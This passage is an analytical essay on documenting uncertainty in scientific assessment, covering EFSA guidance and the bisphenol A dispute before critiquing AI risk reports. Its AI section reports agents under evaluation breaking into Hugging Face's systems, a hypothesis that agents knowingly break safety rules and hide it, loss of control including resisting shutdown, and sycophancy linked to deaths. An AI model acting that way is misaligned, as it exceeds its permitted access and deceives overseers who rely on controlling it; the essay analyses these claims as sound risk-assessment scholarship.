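Before it starts rating, a panel can find this kind of mistake by asking what a top score on each line would imply for the answer. If a top score would fit either a yes or a no, the line measures the wrong thing. In this case the scale could have been "same as oxamyl's", "unknown" and "different".

The biochemistry line of evidence bears most directly on the question, and all four pesticides score zero on it. Most of the evidence for dicofol and tebuconazole is therefore about whether they affect the nervous system at all. Their probabilities of 40% and 30% must depend heavily on the experts' prior beliefs about how often pesticides with similar effects share a key event. Those beliefs may be well founded, but the report should list them as a separate assumption.

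Experts can estimate each part of the question separately, which shows how they reached the overall probability. If they were 90% sure that a pesticide affects the autonomic nervous system, 70% sure that, if so, it shares a key event with oxamyl, and 80% sure that this event causes the harm, the overall probability would be 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 50%. A critic could then challenge the 70% estimate and accept the other two.

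The example also shows the limits of verbal labels. On the draft scale that the assessors used, dicofol at 40% is "as likely as not", while beta-cyfluthrin at 33% is "unlikely", the same label as tebuconazole at 30%. A reader who sees only the labels could think the 7-point difference between dicofol and beta-cyfluthrin is much larger. On the final scale, 33% is on the boundary between two categories.

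### Are these numbers falsely precise?

Critics of elicitation often object that nobody can tell a 33% probability from a 30% one. They argue that such figures make guesswork look like measurement, and that saying "unlikely" would be more honest and more useful to a risk manager.

EFSA replies that words are ambiguous. One reader may take "unlikely" to mean 30% and another 5%, so using the word hides the imprecision without reducing it. The companion opinion by Benford and colleagues gives two further reasons for using numbers. Words such as "negligible" tend to include value judgements that assessors have no authority to make, and many decisions involve comparing quantities anyway, such as the amount of a substance people eat and the amount that causes harm.

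Benford and colleagues respond that experts who find their figures too precise should change them, for example to a range such as 10–33%, or only "below 50%". To critics who call the figures subjective, they reply that all scientific assessment involves judgement, even when the data are good. Experts also don't need extensive data to give a probability, as long as the question is well defined and they have some relevant evidence.

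The argument about words is convincing, but the one about precision is less so, because it relies on experts noticing that they are too precise, and overconfident people usually don't. All the probabilities in the pesticide table are single figures, although the method allowed ranges. A range of 25–45% for dicofol would have been easier to defend than 40%.

The best answer to the objection would be a track record. If experts give 90% to a hundred conclusions, about 90 should turn out to be correct. EFSA could check this only for questions that later research settles, and even with the large vitamin D trials, it is debatable whether they tested the same question. Until somebody checks, a risk manager should treat an elicited probability as a clear statement of what the experts believe, which may still be wrong.

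### Leaving out one line at a time

Influence analysis tests how much the conclusion changes when the panel changes an input or a choice it made. It is optional under EFSA's rules, but Hardy and colleagues recommend a simple version that works for almost any assessment, in which the panel leaves out each line of evidence in turn and checks how the conclusion changes. A panel can do the same with individual studies.

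Three studies addressed the salt question. Two urine studies gave 9 and 8 grams a day, and a very precise food-diary survey gave 6. The panel can pool the results using the survey's figure as reported, or after correcting it to 9 grams to account for the salt that people forget to record.

| Left out | Pooled estimate, diaries as reported | Pooled estimate, diaries corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
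| Nothing | 6.5 g | 8.8 g |
| First urine study | 6.1 g | 8.5 g |
| Second urine study | 6.4 g | 9.0 g |
| Diary survey | 8.8 g | 8.8 g |

If the diaries are used as reported, the answer depends almost entirely on them. Removing either urine study changes it by less than half a gram, while removing the diaries raises it by more than 2 grams. After the correction, removing any single study changes the answer little. A third urine study like the others would therefore add little, and the panel would learn much more by finding out how much salt diarists leave out.

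This method can give false reassurance when lines of evidence share a fault. Suppose two diary surveys both miss the salt people add at the table. Removing one changes the estimate little, because the other still pulls it down. The panel should therefore also remove both together, along with any other evidence that depends on the same data or assumption.

Complementary lines of evidence need a different test, because removing one leaves no answer. For example, a panel that calculates a margin of safety by dividing a toxic dose by an intake can double or halve each number and check whether the margin is still large enough.

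A conclusion that experts reached by discussion is harder to test. The experts can estimate what probability they would have given without one line of evidence, but they can't forget having read it. A second group that never saw that evidence would give a better test, if the panel has the resources for one.

The panel should treat choices of method the same way. With the diaries as reported, a random-effects model gives about 7.6 grams instead of 6.5. If the ministry would act only above 7 grams, that choice alone could determine whether it acts, and the panel has to tell the ministry so.

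When the analysis reveals a weak point, the panel can return to an earlier step, for example to search for more studies or split the question. EFSA's guidance allows the panel to stop when the assessment is good enough for the decision, or when the agreed time and money run out.

### The summary table and the test of repeatability

EFSA offers an optional one-page table for summarising the assessment of each question. A panel that doesn't use the table must put the same information where readers can easily find it. The last column shows how the salt panel might fill it in.

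| Row | What the panel writes | Salt example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | The exact question | How many grams of salt a day do the town's adults eat on average this year? |
| Assemble: select evidence | How it searched for, selected and extracted the evidence, including any systematic review or expert elicitation | Systematic review of surveys and urine studies; details in section 2 |
| Assemble: lines of evidence | A numbered list that identifies standalone and complementary lines, conclusions from earlier questions, and required evidence that is missing | 1. Two urine studies. 2. One diary survey. Both lines are standalone. No required evidence is missing |
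| Weigh: methods | The type of method, and where to find the details | Standard errors for random error, expert discussion for bias and relevance; section 3 |
| Weigh: results | Where all the ratings appear together, and a brief summary if possible | Diaries miss about a third of salt; full ratings in section 4 |
| Integrate: methods | The type of method used within and between lines | Meta-analysis after correcting the diaries, then expert elicitation |
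| Integrate: results | The possible answers and the relative support for each | Below 7 g: 10%; 7–10 g: 75%; above 10 g: 15% |

The table is a guide to the report and can't replace it. Hardy and colleagues require the report to present the full ratings together in a form that lets readers compare the lines of evidence. The panel also has to justify its methods, identify the evidence it excluded, and explain where and how it used expert judgement.

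The panel should document every step in enough detail for others to repeat it. Others may reach different results, because experts may judge the same evidence differently, but they should be able to see where they disagree. The mutagenicity example only partly meets this standard, because a reader could rerun the nine computer models and check their scores but could not repeat the step from those results to a probability of 90%.

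Before publishing, a panel could ask a colleague who took no part in the work to trace one exclusion, one rating and the final probability, using only the draft report. The report needs more explanation wherever the colleague has to ask a question.

The panel should put the uncertainty analysis where readers can easily find it, possibly in one or more separate sections. It also prepares a short version for the executive summary, which gives the overall probability in the simplest possible terms and briefly describes any doubts the panel could not quantify. On wording, EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* recommends "central estimate" instead of "best estimate", because "best" suggests that the panel prefers that value.

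Finally, Benford and colleagues tell assessors to compare the uncertainty analysis with the conclusion. If the summary states that a supplement prevents falls but page 40 gives this a probability of 70%, the panel has to review both and revise whichever the evidence doesn't support.

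## The bisphenol A assessment and the dispute over it

Manufacturers use bisphenol A (BPA) to make hard plastic bottles and the linings of food cans, and traces of it get into food. In April 2023 EFSA cut BPA's tolerable daily intake (TDI), the amount people can consume every day for life without appreciable harm, by a factor of 20,000. Germany's BfR and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, both rejected the new TDI. *Re-evaluation of the risks to public health* (Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues, 2023) documents how EFSA's panel on food contact materials arrived at it, in enough detail for a reader to find the steps on which the agencies disagree.

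### A protocol tried out on old studies

The previous TDI, from 2015, was 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day. EFSA called it temporary because it was unsure about the effects of low doses. In 2016 the European Commission asked EFSA to set a full TDI, and to prepare a protocol first. EFSA published the protocol in 2017 after a public consultation.

The working group then tested the protocol on studies that EFSA had already assessed. Software used preset criteria to sort each study into one of three tiers of reliability, with Tier 1 the best. The criteria placed every animal study in Tier 1 or Tier 3, so the group revised them. It also let experts overrule the software if they gave a reason. The revised version's ratings matched the experts' in 43 of 47 appraisals. It was sensible to adjust the rules on old studies before applying them to new ones, but the match shows only that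 the software reproduces these experts' judgement, and both could be wrong about the same study.

The panel reports where it changed the plan. It moved the end of the literature search from August to 15 October 2018 because CLARITY, a large American research programme that tested BPA in rats, was late. It searched for studies of DNA damage until July 2021. The rest of the search had ended four and a half years before the opinion appeared.

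### From 13,643 records to one type of immune cell

| Stage | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Titles and abstracts screened | 13,643 |
| Full texts screened | 3,231 |
| Studies formally appraised | 548 |
| Studies appraised or reviewed in narrative form | 810 |

The components the panel lists for the last figure add up to 850, and a footnote attributes the difference to studies that belong in several categories. The chapter on immunity also refers to 42 animal studies, while the summary table has 43. Neither discrepancy affects the TDI, and readers can notice them only because the panel published its counts.

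The panel sorted the evidence into eight categories of harm, such as effects on reproduction or the immune system, and divided most of these into clusters of related measurements. A cluster is roughly what Hardy and colleagues call a line of evidence. For each cluster and each period of life when exposure occurred, the panel rated an effect of BPA as Very Likely, Likely, As Likely As Not, or Not Likely, or judged the evidence inadequate. It then included the effects rated Likely or Very Likely in the dose calculations.

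Two of the panel's rules influenced these results. First, a cluster's overall label was the highest it received for any period of exposure. Cellular immunity was Likely for exposure before weaning and Not Likely for the other two periods with data, so its overall label was Likely. This rule makes sense if young animals are more sensitive, but it gives a cluster with data for four periods more chances of a high label than a cluster with data for one.

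Second, the panel weighed a group of human studies only if it contained at least two studies and at least one had found a statistically significant effect. It made an exception for thyroid effects because the 2015 opinion had considered them relevant. Requiring a significant effect selects evidence by its results, which a protocol is supposed to prevent. This probably did little damage here, because no group of human studies was rated Likely, but readers don't see the groups that found no significant effect.

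### The human studies

The panel gave the human studies little weight because all of them had measured BPA poorly. The body excretes nearly all BPA within a day or two, so a single urine sample mainly reflects recent meals. Under the revised protocol, the panel put any study that failed the question about exposure in Tier 3, whatever its other qualities. The long-term studies of asthma and allergy otherwise did well, including in how they identified illness and adjusted for confounding.

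If the errors in measuring exposure are random, they tend to hide an effect rather than create one. It therefore matters that the panel found a link when it pooled the studies of childhood exposure and asthma (combined estimate 1.39, 95% confidence interval 1.13 to 1.71). The other three combinations, which involved wheezing or exposure before birth, gave no significant result. The panel treated the link as support for the animal data and rated it As Likely As Not.

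The panel expanded its discussion of human immune studies after the public consultation, and the consultation draft had already based the TDI on an immune effect. If the pooling was part of that expansion, the panel knew which result would support its draft conclusion. Pooling the other human clusters in the same way would have been a fairer test.

### Why the panel chose Th17 cells

Th17 cells are white blood cells that promote inflammation. Luo and colleagues (2016) gave pregnant mice drinking water containing BPA until their pups were three weeks old, at doses of about 0.5, 5 or 50 micrograms per kilogram a day. The share of Th17 cells in the pups' spleens rose with the dose. The panel put this study in Tier 1 and chose the rise in Th17 cells as the critical effect, the one on which it would base the TDI.

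The panel cites three other mouse studies as support for the effect on Th17 cells. One is in Tier 3. The other two come from a single research group and used only one dose. When the panel discusses a different immune effect, it says these two papers may be one study and gives this as a reason for caution. It doesn't mention this for Th17 cells, although the overlap would leave two independent supporting studies instead of three.

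### From mice to 0.2 nanograms

The calculation has three steps:

1. The panel fitted a curve to the mouse data and estimated the dose that raises the share of Th17 cells by 40%. This is a benchmark dose. To be cautious it used the lower confidence limit, which works out at about 530 nanograms per kilogram a day.
2. It converted this into a human dose. After the same dose per kilogram, people have about 64 times as much unmetabolised BPA in their blood as mice, so the panel multiplied by 0.0155. The result, 8.2 nanograms, is the reference point.
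3. It divided the reference point by 50. This factor combines 2.5 for remaining differences between mice and people, 10 for differences among people, and 2 for uncertainty. The answer is 0.164, which the panel rounded to 0.2 nanograms.

The extra factor of 2 came from expert knowledge elicitation. For each of 21 clusters of effects, experts first gave the probability that at least one effect in the cluster occurs in animals and is relevant and harmful to people. They then estimated the lowest benchmark dose for such an effect. Sixteen experts assessed the two immune clusters that mattered most, and two or three assessed each of the others.

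Each expert then adjusted the combined result for uncertainties the calculation had left out. On average, they thought it 57–73% probable that the lowest benchmark dose was below 8.2 nanograms. The probability would be about 5% if random error in the mouse data were the only uncertainty. The panel therefore doubled the safety factor, so that the true value was about equally likely to be above or below the resulting figure.

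The probability is this high partly because the experts were estimating the lowest benchmark dose across many clusters. If each of 21 independent clusters had a 5% chance of a benchmark dose below 8.2 nanograms, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.95²¹, or 66%. In practice one cluster, allergic lung inflammation, had the most influence at low doses, and the experts differed substantially about it. The average doesn't show that disagreement, though the panel does report that individual answers covered a wider range than 57–73%.

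The opinion contains enough numbers for an influence analysis. Each row below changes one choice and keeps the others. The factor of 50 also stays the same, except where a row removes part of it. The figures are approximate because the panel would have had to re-estimate the extra factor for a different reference point.

| Choice changed | TDI before rounding, nanograms per kg a day |
| --- | --- |
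| None | 0.16 |
| No extra factor for uncertainty | 0.33 |
| Human blood levels from one of the two volunteer studies instead of both | 0.11 or 0.31 |
| Human blood levels from the computer model used in 2015 | 0.72 |
| Th17 cells replaced by the next most sensitive effect | No more than 1.1 |
| Th17 cells replaced by kidney weight in mice, the critical effect in 2015 | 2,800 |

The elaborate elicitation changed the TDI by a factor of 2, less than the choice of human blood data might have. The choice of effect matters far more, but dropping Th17 cells alone would not bring the TDI close to its old value. Changes in ovarian follicles, sperm motility and uric acid also appeared at very low doses, with reference points at most seven times higher than the one for Th17 cells. To get a TDI in the hundreds of nanograms, a critic would have to reject those effects too or change several other parts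 of the calculation.

The draft TDI in 2021 was 0.04 nanograms. After the consultation, the panel made several changes, including raising the benchmark for Th17 cells from 20% to 40%, and the TDI rose fivefold to 0.2 nanograms. The Committee on Toxicity (2023) notes that average and high consumers of every age would exceed either value by at least two orders of magnitude, so the change did not affect the conclusion that BPA in food is a health concern.

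### Where the agencies disagree

BfR had already found significant deficiencies in EFSA's draft opinion. After the final opinion, it proposed its own TDI of 200 nanograms per kilogram of body weight a day, which is 1,000 times EFSA's new value and a twentieth of EFSA's 2015 value.

EU law obliges EFSA and another EU agency to explain a scientific disagreement in a joint public document if they can't resolve it. EMA (2023) is that document for the two EU agencies, and it gives both sides' arguments. The main disagreements, including BfR's, fall at different steps:

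| Step | Objection | EFSA's position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selecting evidence | EMA wants the main evidence to come from studies that follow official guidelines | The protocol admits academic studies and judges each on its merits |
| Relevance | BfR and EMA doubt that more Th17 cells in mice means harm to people | The change is linked to inflammatory disease, and a harmful effect need not be a disease itself |
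| Integration | EMA wants direct evidence that the change leads to disease | Several kinds of study can together establish the link |
| Uncertainty | EMA objects to extrapolating from mice to human disease without data for it | Experts estimated the probability of harm, but no method existed for one part of the extrapolation |

EMA and EFSA selected studies differently. EMA relies mainly on the guideline studies that companies must submit when they want to sell a medicine. EFSA was not assessing an application, so nobody had to supply such studies, and it used those its search found. *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A*, an analysis by Germany's Senate Commission on Food Safety, notes that authorities' tolerable daily intakes (TDIs) for BPA have differed by a factor of 250,000, and lists the difficulty of choosing suitable studies as one of the main reasons. *European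 Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority*, a commentary that supports the new TDI, praises EFSA for including academic studies.

A panel that relied on guideline studies could miss the early loss of fertility that fewer ovarian follicles might indicate, because, as EFSA points out, those studies would not test for it. But hundreds of academic studies with many measurements each will produce some low values by chance, and a panel that bases its TDI on the lowest value is likely to pick one of these. The EFSA panel's requirement that an effect be at least Likely reduces this risk but can't remove it.

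The agencies also disagree about whether the increase in Th17 cells in mice is relevant to human health. BfR emphasises that the mice with more of these cells showed no sign of harm. EMA accepts that the cells increased but sees too little evidence that this leads to allergic disease in people. EFSA concedes that Th17 cells don't directly cause the type of allergy EMA is referring to, which depends on an antibody called IgE, but says they play a part in psoriasis, multiple sclerosis and some forms of asthma.

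EFSA's best evidence on this point is that drugs that block the signals of Th17 cells help people with some chronic inflammatory diseases. This shows that the cells matter in human illness, but not that the increase in the mice would be large enough to make anybody ill. BfR's objection is mostly about the size of the increase.

EMA also notes that the CLARITY programme found no immune damage in rats at low doses. EFSA replies that CLARITY did not examine Th17 cells in mice. According to the opinion, the studies of exposure from the womb into adulthood, including CLARITY's main long-term experiment, did not measure these cells. The rat results are therefore weak evidence against a rise in Th17 cells, though they do count against BPA causing obvious immune disease at these doses.

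**Integration.** EFSA and EMA both accept that a TDI can be based on an early change in the body rather than on a disease. EMA requires studies designed to show that the change leads to the disease, while EFSA lets a panel establish the link by combining separate findings: BPA raises Th17 cells in mice, Th17 cells contribute to inflammation, and inflammation contributes to disease.

EMA and EFSA differ in the same way over fertility. EMA objects that rodents can compensate for slower sperm, and that the follicle study reported only ratios, not counts for each animal. EFSA replies that it had used sperm measurements before, in its assessment of dioxins. Fewer follicles also fit with signs of early reproductive ageing in female animals. Researchers could meet EMA's standard by giving mice BPA and following them long enough to observe both the early change and any loss of fertility. The experiment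 could also test EFSA's argument by showing whether the early change leads to lower fertility.

EFSA answers some of EMA's doubts by pointing to the elicitation, in which experts estimated a 57–73% probability that an effect is relevant and harmful to people. But those experts used EFSA's definition of harm, and EMA's is narrower, so their estimate can't settle the disagreement over what counts as harm. EMA's experts could answer the same question using EMA's definition. Comparing the two results would show how much of the dispute is about the evidence from mice and how much is about the definition.

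The panel's probabilities also leave out uncertainty about how much to adjust the TDI to allow for the fact that a change in Th17 cells is an early effect and not a disease. The panel had neither data nor guidance for deciding this. Lambré and colleagues state the omission, as EFSA's rules require. This uncertainty is close to the centre of the dispute, so the probabilities do not cover everything that BfR and EMA question.

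EMA also points out that Europeans' urine contains far more BPA than it would if their intake stayed within the new TDI, and takes this as a reason to doubt that such small amounts have any effect. This argument is weak by itself, because widespread exposure above a limit is evidence against the limit only if the people exposed are unharmed, and the human studies are too poor to show that.

The joint report concludes that the two agencies can't agree on a TDI because they have different purposes, methods and definitions of harm. A panel could discover such differences much earlier by asking other agencies to comment on its definition of harm while it is writing the protocol. EFSA consulted on its protocol, but the dispute over the definition of harm remained.

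### The missing exposure data

The Commission did not ask for a new estimate of how much BPA people consume. The panel compared its TDI with EFSA's estimates from 2015, although the EU had since tightened its rules on BPA. It argued that the estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds to change the conclusion.

BfR's *Bisphenol A in everyday products* adjusts the 2015 figures to estimate that adults take in 130 to 410 nanograms per kilogram a day. These intakes are 650 to 2,050 times EFSA's TDI, so better data would hardly affect EFSA's conclusion. But BfR's TDI of 200 nanograms falls inside the range. If BfR is right about the hazard, current data are needed to tell whether typical adults are above or below the limit, and BfR has started to collect them. The gap in this complementary line of evidence therefore matters much more to BfR's conclusion than to EFSA's.

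### What the Commission did

In 2023 the EU still allowed BPA in most plastics and coatings that touch food, as long as no more than 0.05 milligrams of it migrated into each kilogram of food. The EU had banned BPA in materials for infants' food, according to the Food Packaging Forum.

In December 2024 the Commission adopted Regulation (EU) 2024/3190, which bans BPA in food contact materials such as plastics, can linings and inks, with a few exceptions. Most products had until July 2026 to comply, and some have until January 2028. The Commission acted after EFSA's opinion and despite objections to it, but the ban doesn't prove that EFSA's TDI is right. Adults at the upper end of BfR's intake range exceed BfR's TDI as well as EFSA's, so a cautious risk manager could have reached a similar decision with either one.

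### What has happened to the guidance since

The BPA opinion follows the 2017 guidance closely. Its chapter on methods for assessing DNA damage uses the guidance's three steps almost word for word. The panel says it used expert judgement because the studies were too numerous and too varied for a quantitative method. It concluded that BPA is "Unlikely to Very Unlikely" to damage DNA directly, which on EFSA's scale means a probability of 5–33%. One opinion can't show how consistently other panels follow the guidance, especially on smaller assessments with less time and fewer staff.

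EFSA has also added to the guidance, with documents on uncertainty in 2018 and on protocols in 2023. In 2024 its Scientific Committee published guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies, which observe or test effects in people. The 2024 guidance explains the typical biases of each study design and how to adapt a risk-of-bias checklist to the question. It also explains how to combine human studies with one another and then with other evidence, and how to use them to calculate a safe dose.

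This advice covers a part of the procedure that the 2017 document left largely to each panel. The BPA panel had to decide for itself what to do with human studies that measured exposure poorly but were otherwise sound. A panel facing similar studies now has more detailed advice, though it still has to judge how far the poor measurements could have distorted the results, and in which direction.

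## What published AI risk assessments record and omit

Readers could trace the bisphenol A dispute to particular steps because EFSA's panel had recorded them. EFSA's rules don't bind people who assess AI, but its three unconditional requirements are still a useful test of their work, because a critic needs the same information to find a weak step. To apply them, take one risk claim from an AI document and ask:

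1. What exact question does the claim answer?
2. How did the assessors search for evidence, and what did they exclude?
3. How did they group the evidence, and by what rule did they weigh it?
4. Is the conclusion a range of answers with probabilities, a confidence word such as "likely", or a bare statement?
5. Can a reader see where experts disagreed?

Reporting disagreement isn't one of EFSA's three requirements, but it follows from the demand for a range of answers, because an answer that only a minority of experts support may still belong in the range.

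### The UN panel on loss of control

A UN General Assembly resolution established the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. In September 2026 the panel published its first thematic brief, which it announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief concerns AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

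The panel's main claim is that stopping this incident gives no assurance that humans can reliably keep AI agents under control. Suppose that humans who can reliably control such agents stop every incident, and humans who can't still stop nine in ten. Stopping one incident then has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1, in favour of reliable control, so it hardly changes the odds. The claim is also easy to defend because it commits the panel to little, since it would be equally true if the probability of losing control within a year were 0.1% or 50%.

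The panel defines loss of control as the point when humans can no longer reliably steer an autonomous AI system, limit what it does or shut it down. This definition makes the claim clearer, but the claim still has no time period, and "reliably" could mean nine times in ten or 9,999 in 10,000. A question with one correct answer might be "Before the end of 2027, will any AI agent keep running for more than a week after its developer tries to shut it down?"

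The announcement also gives two explanations of the incident. The "default interpretation" is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity and that AI capabilities are improving faster than safeguards. The other, which the panel calls "more insidious and grave", is that current training methods can give agents goals of their own, so that they knowingly break safety rules and hide what they do. Both could be true. "Default" suggests that the panel thinks the first explanation has more support, while "grave" describes how bad the second would be. Neither word gives a probability, which a government would need when deciding whether to spend money on better network security or on research into training.

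The panel does better than many EFSA opinions in one respect, because its co-chair Yoshua Bengio gives a simple conceptual model of how humans could lose control of AI. This could happen if an AI system has a misaligned goal (one that people did not intend), it is able to pursue that goal, and nothing around it prevents this. The three conditions are complementary, and a critic can challenge any of them. Bengio says that all three occurred together in a real system, not in a laboratory. Hugging Face's systems were real, but the agents were taking a test, so the panel has to judge how relevant their behaviour is to agents in ordinary use.

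Bengio adds that this is not an isolated observation of misaligned goals, and the brief discusses wider research. The other observations could form a second line of evidence. How much they add depends on whether they come from different models and different kinds of test, or from several tests that share a design.

The panel neither predicts severe loss of control nor treats its uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. EFSA would accept "inconclusive" as an answer only if the members can't rule out any probabilities.

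### A claim about deaths and a rule about consensus

The panel's preliminary report, released on 1 July 2026, is much broader. It covers seven domains, including AI science, economics, human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to reinforce what users already believe, whether or not it is accurate. The panel states that this behaviour "has been linked to several severe mental health incidents, including documented deaths", as quoted in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

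"Linked to" could mean that a relative blamed the chatbot, that a doctor found harmful messages in the chat history, or that researchers compared users with similar non-users. These kinds of evidence differ greatly in weight. The panel also reports that more than a billion people use conversational AI every week. Some of them would have a mental health crisis in any week even if chatbots had no effect. Incident reports can show that a chatbot encouraged a particular person, but not how many crises would not have happened without chatbots. A panel needs a comparison group to estimate that number, and it should record a data gap if nobody has studied one.

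The panel's co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters that the panel had been cautious and included only findings with broad scientific consensus. This protects the panel from making claims that most experts reject, but it also leaves out the disagreements that a government may most need to hear about. If 60% of specialists think a risk is serious and 40% think it negligible, the panel may leave the finding out, and a reader can't distinguish it from a risk that nobody considered. The rule could hide reassuring findings as well as alarming ones. The panel could keep the rule for the main text and add a list of the excluded claims, with the range of views on each.

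A consensus rule is also poorly suited to a problem the panel itself has raised. Xinhua reports the panel's warning that clear evidence may arrive too late to use. Governments that have to act earlier will depend on contested evidence, so they need to know how probable the contested claims are.

### What STREAM requires of developers

AI developers publish their own assessments in model reports, also called system cards, when they release a model. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues write in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) that many of these reports lack enough detail for outsiders to judge the tests. The paper proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological weapons benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. Twenty-three experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies advised on the standard.

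One of their examples is OpenAI's 2025 report on its model o3. OpenAI changed the multiple-choice questions in a published benchmark on laboratory protocols to open-ended ones. This made the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders can't interpret the score unless they know exactly what changed. Other reports state that a model scored above the human average without specifying which humans it was compared with. A low score can also be ambiguous, because the model may lack the ability, the testers may have used poor prompts, or the safeguards may have blocked answers that a determined user could still obtain.

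Five of the checklist's six parts concern the tests themselves. Developers explain which threat a test is relevant to and give an example question. They describe how they wrote and graded the test, which version of the model they used, and which safeguards were active. They report the scores with a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs, and either compare the scores with human performance or explain why they didn't. They state which results, if any, would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability.

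The remaining part covers how developers interpret the results. They should

- state their overall conclusion about the model's capabilities or risk, and connect it to the test results;
- state what would show the conclusion to be wrong, and whether they registered this in advance;
- predict how models will perform in the near future;
- report how much time they allowed for interpreting the results before deployment;
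- describe any notable disagreements about what the results mean.

Suppose a developer concludes that its model can't help a novice make a pathogen. It might add, "We would withdraw this conclusion if the model outscored trained biologists on our troubleshooting test." If the developer writes that sentence before the test, it acts as a small EFSA protocol, because the developer can't quietly move the threshold afterwards. After a few releases, readers can also check such predictions to learn how far to trust the developer's judgement, which nobody has done for the probabilities that EFSA's experts give.

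McCaslin and colleagues note that staff often run and review these tests under intense time pressure, so the time allowed for interpretation matters. A reader who learns that staff had two days to interpret the results will reasonably expect more mistakes than if they had six weeks.

STREAM covers how well developers report their tests, not how good the tests are, so a poor test could satisfy the checklist if it were described well. The checklist also doesn't require developers to list every test they ran. If a company ran ten benchmarks and published only the six with reassuring results, each of the six could meet all the criteria for individual tests. Under EFSA's requirement to identify excluded evidence, the company would have to disclose the other four. McCaslin and colleagues discuss selective testing and disclosure as a known problem, so a future version could require a full list of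 tests.

### From a test score to a risk

A benchmark score can indicate that a capability exists, but even a fully documented score does not show how likely people are to use that capability or how much harm would follow. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, explains why. Test designers use controlled, simplified conditions so that they can reproduce results and compare them across models. Risk modeling, however, requires information about what happens when attackers adapt, defenders respond and a plan has many steps.

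In EFSA's terms, a benchmark score is a complementary line of evidence. It helps the panel assess hazard, but the panel still needs the equivalent of exposure data.

Suppose criminals attempt a three-step cyberattack 10 times a year. Their chances of completing the steps are 50%, 40% and 20%, each assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. The chance of completing all three is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 4%, so the criminals succeed 0.4 times a year on average. A developer then reports that its new model solves 70% of benchmark tasks resembling the second step.

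The panel can't just replace 40% with 70%, because criminals who use the model might complete the step 45% of the time if real defenders notice them, or 90% of the time if they can try repeatedly. The first figure gives 0.45 successful attacks a year and the second gives 0.9. Even with a perfect description of the benchmark, the panel would not know which is closer to the truth.

The steps also depend on one another. Jackson and colleagues point out that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, although AI capabilities tend to improve together. An AI model good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. If the new AI model raised the chance of success at every step by half, successful attacks would rise to 1.35 a year, more than three times the original number. A panel that adjusted only the second step would expect 0.6. Estimating all the links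 is hard because a risk model with five inputs has 10 pairs of inputs, and one with ten has 45.

Jackson and colleagues review a method by Murray and colleagues that starts from historical data and then uses expert judgement to convert benchmark scores into changes at each step. This is a reasonable way to connect scores to risk, but the conversion becomes the most important judgement in the assessment. A panel should report it on a separate line, for example: "Experts judged that a score of 70% raises success at step two from 40% to 55%, with a range of 45–75%." If the panel reports only the score and the final risk, readers will think the test produced the risk estimate.

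Risk models have two further limits. Assessors can model only some of the ways harm could happen, so workshop participants thought many current methods in effect give a lower bound on the risk. A low total is therefore poor evidence of safety. And because the catastrophes haven't happened, nobody can check the models against outcomes the way insurers check flood models against flood records. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing several models with different assumptions. Agreement between them is reassuring only if they don't all rely on the same benchmark or experts.

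### Probabilities from 272 experts

The UN panel describes evidence without giving a probability. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives probabilities but does not describe the evidence. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and involved 272 experts from 37 countries.

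For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments take no additional measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. Without additional measures, the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest average was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9 to 26.4), for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With pragmatic efforts, it fell to 12%.

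These figures have the form that EFSA asks for, but the question the experts were asked has more than one correct answer. Harm counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. One expert may have been thinking of a pandemic and another of a very expensive software failure. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity, and also that the thresholds may not be equally severe. A loss of $50 billion fits no level, because "severe" ends at $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion.

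The confidence interval, which is also easy to misread, describes how much the average would vary with a different sample of experts, not how much the experts disagree. Suppose 50 experts say 1% and 50 say 42%. The average is 21.5%, with an interval of about 17.5% to 25.5%, although no expert gave a figure near that range. The real answers were surely less extreme, but Saeri and colleagues report that experts diverged sharply on how probable catastrophic outcomes are. They have published all their data, so a reader can look up the spread, but someone who sees only the headline figure will think the experts agree much more than they do.

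The study's main omissions are a list of the evidence that the experts considered and a rule for weighing it. The supplementary files include the experts' reasons as well as their ratings, though reasons were optional in the first round. One expert argued that dangerous capabilities emerge as developers scale up AI systems, which makes them hard to predict and control. That is a reason to worry, but it would support a probability of 5% just as well as 21.5%. Without the list and the rule, a panel can't remove one line of evidence to see how the figure changes. If a new experiment contradicts one of the experts' assumptions, nobody can work out the new probability without asking the experts again.

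The experts may also be too pessimistic. They were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accuracy, and some had nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists gave higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than successful forecasters did. Saeri and colleagues also find their results broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That leaves a lot of room for error, because a tenth of 21.5% is about 2%, which is "extremely unlikely" on EFSA's scale.

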